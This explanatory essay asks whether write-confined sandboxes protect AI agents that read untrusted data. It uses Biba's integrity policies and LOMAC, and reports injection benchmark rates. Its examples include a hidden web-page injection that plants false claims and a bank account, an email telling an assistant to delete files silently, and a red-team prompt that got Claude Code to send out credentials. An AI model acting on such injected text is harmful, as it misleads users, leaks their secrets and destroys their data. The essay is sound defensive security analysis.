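# Whether reading untrusted data compromises AI agents that can only write inside a sandbox

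## The rule, the attack and three meanings of "compromised"

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Examples include assistants that edit and run a developer's files, search the web or sort someone's mail. Much of what agents read comes from strangers, some of them hostile. A common precaution, the write-confinement rule, is to let the agent read almost anything but write only to its own store, such as a folder, a set of notes or a memory database. A sandbox enforces this rule by limiting, from outside the model, what the agent's process can read, write and reach.

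What an agent reads affects what it does next, which is a problem for the rule. The rule is appealing because reading a file doesn't change the file, so an agent that can write only inside a sandbox seems harmless whatever it reads.

### What the model receives

Suppose an assistant reads the web and its user's mail and writes notes to one folder. A sandbox stops it from changing anything outside that folder, including the mailbox. The user asks the assistant to compare three roofing firms, using their websites and the quotes they have mailed. One of the web pages is hostile because its owner has hidden text in it meant for AI assistants.

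The assistant has two parts, a language model and a program around it, usually called the harness. The harness sends the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text. A reply that names a tool and its inputs, such as a web address to fetch, is a tool call. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the same division in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model runs in the cloud, and the harness on the developer's laptop runs tests, edits files or creates Git branches as the model directs.

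On each pass, the model has only its training and the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. By the time the assistant writes its first note about roofs, the window contains the user's request, three web pages and several emails, all in one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text).

Other kinds of software keep commands and data apart. Databases once had the same weakness, because an attacker could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the user's input to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. Similarly, Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that telephone callers could once whistle control signals down the line, until a 1980s standard moved those signals to a channel separate from the voices.

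Language models have no such second channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only uses its input to predict the next token. Developers can mark which passages are data and train a model to give instructions priority over anything in those passages. Both measures help, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C thinks it very possible that the vulnerability will never be completely fixed. David C advises putting more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The write-confinement rule is one such safeguard.

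### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker gets instructions into the context window, and the model follows them instead of its assigned task, or alongside it.

In a direct injection, the instructions arrive through the user's own prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's filters check for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user.

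In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, without touching the prompt. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, describe an email that looks like a missed-delivery notice but contains invisible instructions for the assistant to delete as many files as it can and never mention doing so. The user has asked only for a summary of new mail, and the mail program displays only the notice. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *Inside the lethal trifecta*, adds that the agent follows such instructions with the user's privileges.

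The roofing page is an indirect injection, the attack that matters most for an agent with wide reading rights. The attack arrives in untrusted data, meaning any content that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. The two honest firms' pages and all three quotes are therefore untrusted too. Data remains untrusted even when a trustworthy tool loads it. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned project description directly into the model's context.

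Current models resist most such attempts, though the success rate depends heavily on the model and the attacker's persistence. As a simpler rule of thumb for design, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* assumes that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. On that assumption, we need to ask what the roofing assistant could do if it obeyed the page completely.

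### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers divide possible damage into damage to integrity, which concerns who may alter something, and damage to confidentiality, which concerns who may learn it. Microsoft's scheme gives every piece of data an agent takes in a separate label for each, and the two labels vary independently. The hostile roofing page is public and untrusted, a roofer's mailed quote is private and untrusted, and the user's own tax return is private and presumably trustworthy.

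An agent can fail at confidentiality with no attacker anywhere. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't cleared to see them yet, has written to ask about them. A helpful agent might simply tell him. Microsoft's labels catch this by arithmetic on sets of readers. Alex and Priya may read the one mail, Alex and Marco may read the other, and a reply that draws on both may go only to people in both sets:

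$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply on its own authority. Nobody has tampered with anything here, and limiting which files the agent may change would not have helped.

The write-confinement rule limits where an agent can write, which is an integrity control of the kind Kenneth Biba formalized in 1977. It largely gives up the limits on reading that would protect confidentiality.

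### The rule in current products

Coding agents came to follow the rule partly because users tired of approving requests. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask for approval before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent write freely inside the user's workspace, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Codex works similarly. Wiesen writes that by default it can read files almost anywhere and write them in the workspace, the directory where the developer is running it.

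Anthropic's page about the Claude Code sandbox and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* give the details.

| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default workspace mode |
|---|---|---|
| Commands may read | The entire computer, except certain denied directories | Files almost anywhere |
| Commands may write | The working directory, directories the user has added, a temporary directory | The current directory and temporary directories such as /tmp |
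| Read-only inside the writable area | Claude Code's settings and hooks, shell startup files, Git's hooks and configuration, among others | The .git, .codex and .agents directories |
| Network | Closed; new domains need approval | Off |
| Active from the start | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes; some folders begin as read-only |

It is easy to underestimate how much an agent can read. Anthropic notes that Claude Code still lets commands read files that hold credentials by default, so the user has to exclude those files by hand.

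On Windows, the sandbox mechanism itself treats reading and writing differently. Codex runs each command under a write-restricted token, a record of a process's identity that triggers an additional check whenever the process tries to write. The write succeeds only if both the account running the command and at least one identity on a short extra list have permission. That list includes an identity that exists only for the sandbox, and the set-up program gives it write access to the workspace. In a later redesign, OpenAI moved the commands to a separate Windows account so that a firewall could single them out. The new account could not read the real user's files, and Wiesen and colleagues wanted commands to be able to read widely, so they wrote an extra set-up step to restore that access.

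Claude Code's sandbox covers less than the table may suggest. It applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files have separate permissions. In Manual mode, those tools need the user's approval to go outside the starting folder. Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt. With the sandbox off, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user can. Even with the sandbox on, Claude may ask to retry a failed command outside it, unless the user or an administrator has disabled such retries. Codex sandboxes every command by default, but a user can switch the sandbox off. *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration that prevents OpenAI's own staff from doing so, because it permits only the read-only and workspace modes.

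"Own store" is also an odd name for a coding agent's writable area, which is usually the developer's project and contains files that the developer values and that other programs run. Both companies have evidently considered this, since they keep certain files in that area read-only. Anthropic's reason is that a command able to edit them could grant itself new permissions or add code that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. The roofing assistant is a simpler case because its folder holds only notes.

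### What the hostile page can compromise

The phrase "compromised agent" can mean three things. In the roofing example, the compromised part could be the assistant's decisions during this run, the contents of its notes folder, or something outside the sandbox.

The first meaning concerns the agent's decisions. Suppose the hidden text states that the two rival firms have lost their licences and that assistants should leave them out of any comparison. The assistant complies and recommends the attacker's firm. It was allowed to read the page and answer the user, so it has broken no permission, but the user gets bad advice. A plausible lie about the rivals might have the same effect without any instruction. McKerchar calls an injection that goes no further than this "session-scoped", meaning that it stays in the context window and disappears when the session ends.

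The notes folder outlasts the session. If text on the page leads the assistant to record that the user has chosen the attacker's firm and that the deposit goes to a certain bank account, the sandbox will allow the write, because the assistant is permitted to write in that folder. Next week a new run starts with an empty context window, opens the folder and finds a note that the assistant itself wrote. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in stored memory loads again each time the agent starts. The attacker can also destroy what is already in the folder. Anthropic writes that a compromised Claude in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, could still damage the contents of the workspace folder, and that the design aims to keep the damage inside that folder.

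The write-confinement rule deals directly with everything else: the mailbox, the rest of the disk, other programs and other people. An assistant wholly under the page's influence may try to delete the rivals' quotes from the mailbox or plant a command in a file that the computer runs at startup, but the operating system will block the attempt whether or not the model saw through the trick. That is a real advantage over training the model to be careful. An earlier version of *Sandboxing*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, promised that even after a successful injection "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", and gave as examples that the agent could not modify shell startup files or system programs. The promise covered the system around the agent, but not the agent's judgement or the project folder.

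Outside the sandbox, a limit on writing stops only the changes that the agent's own process would make. Fetching a web page sends a request, which can carry private data, so the same document said that file limits must be paired with network limits. Files in the store can also have effects outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to configuring Codex, tells users to treat writes to scripts and build steps as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run those files outside the sandbox. The roofing notes contain nothing to run, but the user may well read the one about the deposit and pay it. The money would then go to the attacker, even though the assistant never wrote outside its folder.

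## Biba's integrity policies and the place of this rule among them

In that example, false information from a web page leads to a bank transfer through several steps, all of which the sandbox permits. Kenneth Biba analysed such chains in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The US Air Force wanted a version of Multics, a time-sharing operating system, that would be safe for classified work. Biba examined who could change information, whereas existing security models dealt with who could see it. The write-confinement rule is one of several policies he compared, but he recommended a different one.

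### Subjects, objects and integrity levels

Biba divides a computer system into subjects, which process information, and objects, which hold it. A running program is a subject and a file is an object. A subject observes, or reads, an object when it examines the information there and what it finds affects the subject's resulting state. Running a program file counts as observing it. A subject modifies an object when it changes what a later observation of the object would find. It invokes another subject when it asks that subject to do something. Biba counts invocation as a special case of modification because the request changes what the other subject does next.

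Every subject and object has an integrity level, written $il(s)$ or $il(o)$, which ranks how much we trust that it hasn't been corrupted. Biba sets an object's level by how much damage sabotaging it would do. A program's level depends on how trustworthy its user is and how much access its job requires. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Nearly everyone should be able to read it, because many harmless programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba introduced a separate scale for integrity.

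In the MITRE report, each level combines a class, such as secret or top secret, with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. Level $a$ is at or below level $b$ (written $a \le b$) if $a$'s class is no higher than $b$'s and $b$ includes all of $a$'s compartments. Some levels are therefore incomparable, such as secret logistics and secret budget control. The expression $\min(a,b)$ means the highest level at or below both $a$ and $b$. Two levels, trusted and untrusted, are enough for most of what follows.

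Biba also distinguishes direct threats, such as a knife attack, from indirect ones, such as poison hidden in food. In a computer, a hostile program might threaten another program directly by overwriting its database, or indirectly by supplying data or code that makes it malfunction later. Indirect prompt injection is an indirect threat in this sense, because it works through the data an agent reads.

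### Three rules about reading

All three of Biba's main policies restrict changes in the same way:

$$s \text{ modifies } o \;\Rightarrow\; il(o) \le il(s)$$

$$s_1 \text{ invokes } s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; il(s_2) \le il(s_1)$$

A subject can change or command only what is at or below its own level, a rule usually called "no write up". The policies differ over what happens when a subject tries to read something less trustworthy than itself.

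Strict integrity forbids it, a rule known as "no read down":

$$s \text{ observes } o \;\Rightarrow\; il(s) \le il(o)$$

The low-water-mark policy allows the read but lowers the reader. If $il'(s)$ is the subject's level immediately afterwards, then

$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\, il(o))$$

A subject's level can therefore fall during its lifetime but never rise. The name comes from the mark that water leaves at its lowest point.

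The ring policy allows any subject to read any object and leaves the subject's level unchanged. Biba named it after the protection rings in the Multics hardware, which numbered parts of a program from most to least privileged.

### The write-confinement rule is the ring policy

The write-confinement rule lets an agent read anything, and its permissions stay the same however much hostile text it reads. In Biba's terms, the sandbox fixes the agent's level at the start, the store is at or below that level, and the agent cannot write anywhere else.

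We need the compartments to make "out of reach" exact. With only two levels, a public wiki page that anyone can edit ranks below a trusted agent, so the ring policy would let the agent edit the page, although the write-confinement rule forbids it. Suppose instead that the agent and its store share a compartment and every other object belongs to a different one. Then nothing outside the store is at or below the agent's level. The ring policy forbids changes to objects at higher or incomparable levels, so the agent can write only to its store.

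Biba's invocation axiom forbids a subject from calling one with a higher integrity level. Suppose the roofing assistant can't touch the mailbox directly but can call a mail program that runs with all the user's rights. It could have the program delete the rivals' quotes without writing outside its folder itself. The mail program ranks above the assistant, so the axiom forbids the call. A sandbox that blocks file writes but leaves such a tool available therefore doesn't implement the ring policy. Biba also points out that an ordinary call, in which the caller waits for a reply, is two invocations, one in each direction. Applying the axiom to both gives $il(\text{tool}) \le il(\text{agent})$ and $il(\text{agent}) \le il(\text{tool})$, so the tool must have the same level as the agent that calls it.

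Windows has used something close to the ring policy since Vista. According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, every process and file has an integrity level, a process can't modify anything above its own level, and reading a less trustworthy file doesn't change the level of the process. Microsoft says it did not try to implement any of the older models, but it makes an assumption similar to Biba's, that either programs that handle untrusted data run at a low level, as Internet Explorer did in its Protected Mode, or something verifies the data before use. Windows doesn't enforce either condition.

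### Can a language model check what it reads?

Biba attached the same condition to the ring policy. Since no outside control stops a subject from reading corrupt data, the subject must validate the data itself, and someone must verify that its program does this properly. Otherwise, in the MITRE report's words, the policy "provides no explicit protection against indirect integrity threats". Biba recommended strict integrity and suggested the ring policy where strict integrity would be too cumbersome.

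*Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba's policies, helps distinguish three things that trusting a program at a certain level could mean. The program might produce output of that level from any input, or only from inputs at that level or higher. Or it might preserve quality, so that its output at any level up to its own is as trustworthy as its inputs. The ring policy requires the first, that the program produce good output from any input. Young, in *Biba's Other Policies*, describes this as assuming that a subject can properly filter the information it receives.

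Conventional programs can do this when their inputs are simple enough. Biba's example is the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, which must accept arguments from untrusted programs. It copies each argument into its own protected memory, where the calling program can't alter it, then checks that the caller had a right to the data and that the specification allows the value. Someone could prove that such code works, because the specification defines what is valid.

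A web page about roofs has no comparable specification. To validate the page, the assistant would have to ignore any instructions in it and avoid recording its false claims as facts.

There are good reasons to think that a language model can't guarantee the first requirement. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a related argument about telling a model to enforce a policy on itself. Security engineers expect a reference monitor, the component that enforces a policy, to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to verify. An instruction in a prompt has none of these properties, since later text can override it and the model may fail to attend to it.

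Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. They begin with how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation $Z$ of a piece of text whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{Z\mid \text{trusted}},\, P_{Z\mid \text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

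Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 1 when the two distributions of representations don't overlap and 0 when they are identical. Any overlap means some error. Next, they show that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that determine tool calls and memory writes. Finally, an attacker can encode one message in infinitely many ways, but training covers only finitely many. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how the attacker encoded it.

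The theorem depends on an overlap between the representations of text from different sources, which is proven only in part. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" has the same initial representation wherever it comes from. Deeper inside the network, representations also reflect position and context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of resistance, so a model could still resist nearly every attack. It doesn't cover decisions that a separate mechanism makes outside the model, so it is no objection to sandboxes.

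The theorem's standard is too weak for Biba's condition, though. Even if a model met it perfectly, its decisions could still depend on the page's meaning, and the page may contain the false claim that two honest roofers have lost their licences. That claim needs no trick of encoding, and the only way to catch it is to check it against a better source.

A model can still be a useful filter. Shkolnikov had an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, first rewrite untrusted text as plain factual statements without commands, and then answer from labelled versions of the result. The defended rate rose from 27% to 94% on held-out tests, and was 87% when attackers adapted to the defence. Shkolnikov presents the model's filtering as something to measure and leaves the authority to act to ordinary code. This also seems to me the right reading of Biba, because his condition requires a verified program and a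 good success rate doesn't verify the model.

### How information moves between levels

Biba defines an information transfer path as a chain of objects $o_1, \dots, o_{n+1}$ and subjects $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in which each $s_i$ observes $o_i$ and then modifies $o_{i+1}$. Under strict integrity and the low-water-mark policy, the end of such a path never ranks above its beginning:

$$il(o_{n+1}) \le il(o_1)$$

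The proof for strict integrity takes one line. At each step, the rule about writing gives the first inequality below and the rule about reading gives the second:

$$il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i) \le il(o_i)$$

So no step goes up, and neither does a chain of steps.

The low-water-mark policy allows subjects to read down, but its demotions have the same effect as a rule against it. After $s_i$ reads $o_i$, its level becomes $\min(il(s_i), il(o_i))$, which is at or below $il(o_i)$. Subjects never regain a level, so $s_i$ is still at or below $il(o_i)$ when it tries to write to $o_{i+1}$. The write succeeds only if $o_{i+1}$ is at or below the subject's current level, and hence at or below $il(o_i)$.

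The ring policy keeps the first inequality but drops the second, so information can move upwards in two steps. Let $o_1$ be the hostile roofing page (untrusted), $s_1$ the assistant (trusted) and $o_2$ the notes folder (trusted). The assistant reads the page, which the policy always permits. It then writes text from the page into the folder, which the policy permits because the folder doesn't rank above the assistant, and untrusted text is now in a trusted file.

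Even the stricter policies depend on some trust in the subject. The theorem covers information that a subject has read, but as Purdue University notes, a program can produce bad information without reading any. By contrast, a program can't leak a secret it has never seen. A language model that invents a roofer's phone number corrupts the notes without an attacker, and none of Biba's policies would stop it.

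### The roofing folder, trusted and untrusted

Each policy's effect depends heavily on the folder's label. In every case below, the web pages and mailed quotes are untrusted.

| | Folder labelled trusted | Folder labelled untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | A trusted assistant can't open the pages or quotes | An assistant that starts as untrusted can read them and save notes |
| Low-water mark | The assistant opens a page, drops to untrusted and can't save notes | The assistant drops to untrusted but can still save notes |
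| Ring policy | The assistant saves notes, and untrusted text enters a trusted folder | The assistant saves notes, and nothing has moved up a level |

If the folder is trusted, only the ring policy lets the assistant finish the job, and it does so by letting the attacker's bank details into the folder. If the folder is untrusted, all three policies let the assistant work, and the ring policy causes no upward flow.

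When a new run opens the untrusted folder after the first week, strict integrity stops a trusted assistant from reading it, the low-water-mark policy lets the assistant read it but demotes the assistant, and the ring policy lets the assistant read it and stay trusted. Under the ring policy, the sandbox still confines the assistant's writing to that folder, so the assistant can't carry the bank details to a higher integrity level by itself, but the user can. In Biba's terms, the user is a subject who reads an untrusted note and then modifies something trusted, the bank balance. The bank details travel from the page through the assistant to the notes, and then through the user to the bank.

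According to the Purdue University lecture, an object's integrity level can describe the quality of its information or the importance of the object, and the quality should be at least as high as the importance. The new "untrusted" label accurately describes the folder's quality, but it didn't help because the notes are as important as before if the user still pays bills from them.

### When the rule is safe for integrity

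We can now say when the write-confinement rule protects integrity without relying on the model's judgement. Let $R$ be everything the agent has read, and let $w$ be the level of the worst of it, or more exactly the highest level that is at or below all of it:

$$w = \min_{o \in R} il(o)$$

Two things have to hold:

1. The store ranks no higher than the worst thing the agent has read, so $il(\text{store}) \le w$.
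2. Nothing that ranks above the store relies on it, whether directly or through something derived from it.

The first condition means that information never rises in integrity level when the agent moves it from what it reads into the store. The second means that everyone who uses the store, or anything made from it, is at or below the store's level, and the rule against writing up keeps their output at or below that level too. So nothing the agent reads can reach a higher level than it started at.

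When the first condition holds, the agent doesn't need its high level. We could lower it to the level of its store, and it could still write to the store and read everything in $R$, since nothing in $R$ ranks below the store. Strict integrity, Biba's preferred policy, would give it the same permissions at that level. The ring policy is safe here because the agent could do the same work if we treated it as an untrusted program.

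For an agent that can browse the web, $w$ is effectively the lowest level, so the store has to be at the lowest level too. The roofing assistant can meet the second condition if the user treats the notes as leads and confirms the bank details with the firm by phone before paying. The phone call is an endorsement, a deliberate check by something trusted that raises the level of the data. The second condition is harder for a coding agent to meet, because other programs run files from its store.

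Both conditions concern information moving to a higher integrity level. An attacker who gets the assistant to delete all the notes harms only an untrusted folder, which doesn't violate any of Biba's axioms.

### The price of a low-water mark

The low-water-mark policy looks like an attractive replacement for the write-confinement rule. The agent could read anything and would lose its more dangerous permissions only after reading something untrusted. Nobody would have to rely on the model as a filter.

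Biba disliked the policy because a subject that reads the wrong file may then be unable to write to objects it needs. According to the MITRE report, there is "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject". If the roofing folder is trusted, the assistant can no longer write to its notes after opening the first web page. Young describes a related problem called label creep, in which a subject's level sinks further than it needs to. Reading an honest roofer's page lowers the assistant's level as much as reading the hostile one.

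For a language model, reinitialising must mean restarting with an empty context window. If the harness restored the assistant's level but kept the conversation, the page's text could still influence the next write, and the proof above would fail. Passing a summary to the new run has the same problem, because a demoted subject wrote the summary.

Biba also considered lowering the object's level. Under this policy, any subject can write to any object, but the object's level drops to the writer's if the writer's is lower. The roofing folder would become untrusted when the demoted assistant saved a note in it. Biba thought this policy ill-suited to computer systems because it reveals improper changes instead of preventing them, and because careless programs would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level. He suggested using a version without enforcement as an audit tool to record how far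 corruption might have spread.

### LOMAC and self-revocation

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on that enforces a low-water-mark policy on Linux, with two integrity levels. System programs and configuration files are high, while users' files, downloads and the network are low. When a high process reads something low, LOMAC demotes it, after which it can't modify high files. LOMAC cannot detect whether the process has actually been corrupted, so it demotes the process either way. Not relying on detection is an advantage when the process is a language model, whose state is even harder to judge from outside.

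LOMAC slowed most work only modestly. Building a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, although one test of starting programs ran 16.4% slower. Users may not have noticed the restrictions much. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of the laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him, and the scientist didn't find out for 11 days. This is weak evidence, because the scientist was using the machine only lightly at the time.

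LOMAC needed some exceptions for compatibility. The program that obtains network settings has to read from the network and then change a system configuration file, which LOMAC is designed to prevent. The system logger has to copy messages from low programs into a high file. LOMAC exempts these and a few others from demotion, including the program for remote logins and a tool that lets administrators promote downloaded files after checking them. Fraser acknowledges that LOMAC would not stop an exempt program from doing damage if an attacker took it over. In effect, the exempt programs run under the ring policy, and someone has to trust each of them to handle its inputs correctly, though they are conventional programs with narrow jobs.

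A more awkward problem arose when LOMAC demoted a process in the middle of a task. In *LWM*, a mailing-list message, Fraser (2000) gives the example of the command `ps auxw | less`, which lists running processes and sends the list to a second program for display. LOMAC demoted the first program when it read some low-level system information. The first program could then no longer write to the high-level pipe connecting the two, so the second program displayed nothing. Fraser solved this by demoting all the programs in such a group together, though this caused trouble for some scheduled jobs.

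Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this problem self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. Most programs cope when the system refuses to open a file, but few expect to lose access to a file that is already open. Programs that lose access this way may crash or leave a half-written file behind. Microsoft gave a similar reason for keeping a low-water mark out of Windows. It reasoned that if a demoted process kept its open connections to high-level objects, other low-level programs might be able to take control of the process and use those connections, but that closing them all would disrupt the process.

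Later systems avoid self-revocation by refusing the read. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes software that works out when a demotion would make a process lose access to its open files, and stops the process from opening the low-integrity file. Zohar (2007) describes the same approach in *mprotect abuse in slim*, which discusses SLIM, IBM's low-water-mark system for Linux. SLIM withdraws write access where it safely can, and otherwise denies the read that would trigger the demotion. Zohar reports that this happened in only a few cases during testing.

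An agent that browses the web would meet such cases much more often, because reading untrusted pages is most of its job. With a trusted notes folder open, the roofing assistant would get an error on its first fetch. That is better than losing the folder halfway through a note, and the user could then decide whether to let the assistant continue without the folder. Designers are nevertheless adapting the low-water mark to agents, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a security result for agents that permanently lose their exploitable tools at the first untrusted read.

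## How often hostile text changes what an agent does

Demoting an agent after one untrusted read restricts it needlessly if the model would have ignored the hostile text. Like Biba's ring policy, the write-confinement rule relies on the model to filter what it reads. Researchers measure how well models do this by planting injections in test tasks and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

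Known attacks succeed against the most resistant current models well under 1% of the time. The success rate rises when the attacker can keep trying, and can exceed 90% when the attacker has practised on the test itself.

### Known attacks

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with several AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States to turn the entries into a benchmark. The version from the first half of 2026 has 37 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. The attackers' goals include leaking private data, destroying files and moving money. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked on one model and tended to work on other models too.

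Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or test report, for Claude Fable 5.1 includes success rates for attacks that use hostile text. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a graphical interface, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

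Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 followed in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

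These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model in September. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had begun running the test with its general misuse filters switched on.

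Extra safeguards help considerably. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on web browsing in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each, using attacks that professional red teamers had developed against an older model. On its own, the model followed 2.64% of them. No attack succeeded after Anthropic added two filters, one that inspects what the tools return before the model acts on it and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. Zero failures in 110 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

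### Many attempts at a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, the attacker has an even chance of success after 693 attempts. Attempts can take very little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. At 0.1%, reaching a thousand agents would produce one success on average. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because expected numbers of successes add up.

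The formula usually overstates how fast the risk grows against a single target. For example, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions and with those of a variant in which no attack can succeed against some targets.

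| Attempts | Measured | Formula with $p = 4.7\%$ | Variant: 63% of targets vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula gives every target the same $p$. In practice, one scenario may be easy to attack and another nearly impossible, and repeated failures are a sign that the attacker has met a hard one. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and there are $n$ scenarios, the average chance of success after $k$ attempts is

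$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The inequality holds because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average.

The last column of the table shows the simplest case of this. It assumes that 37% of targets are immune and that each attempt on the rest succeeds with probability $0.047/0.63$, or about 7.5%. I would not take the immune group literally, because the other two rows were used to set these numbers, which leaves only the middle row to test the assumption, and a thousand attempts might have broken some of those targets too. Still, under this assumption, the flattening of the curve does little to protect a user whose set-up is in the vulnerable group, since at least one of a hundred attempts on that user would almost certainly succeed.

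The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per scenario. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 14 graphical-interface scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%). Those two were in different scenarios, so at least one attack succeeded in one scenario out of seven. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

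The formula's result can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so $p$ rises with $k$. It is uncertain how much this matters outside a laboratory. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that every further attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. Attackers may also get no feedback to learn from. For example, the owner of the hostile roofing page may never find out whether any assistant obeyed it.

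### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves its injections by search and reinforcement learning, with some help from people. For the coding tests in the Fable 5.1 system card, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later ran a stronger version, trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks.

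The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before they act.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
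| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Opus 5's resistance fell from 97% of attempts to 9% in the same 40 scenarios when only the attacker changed. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first, however many attempts they allowed for. The filter cut the attacker's success rate by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

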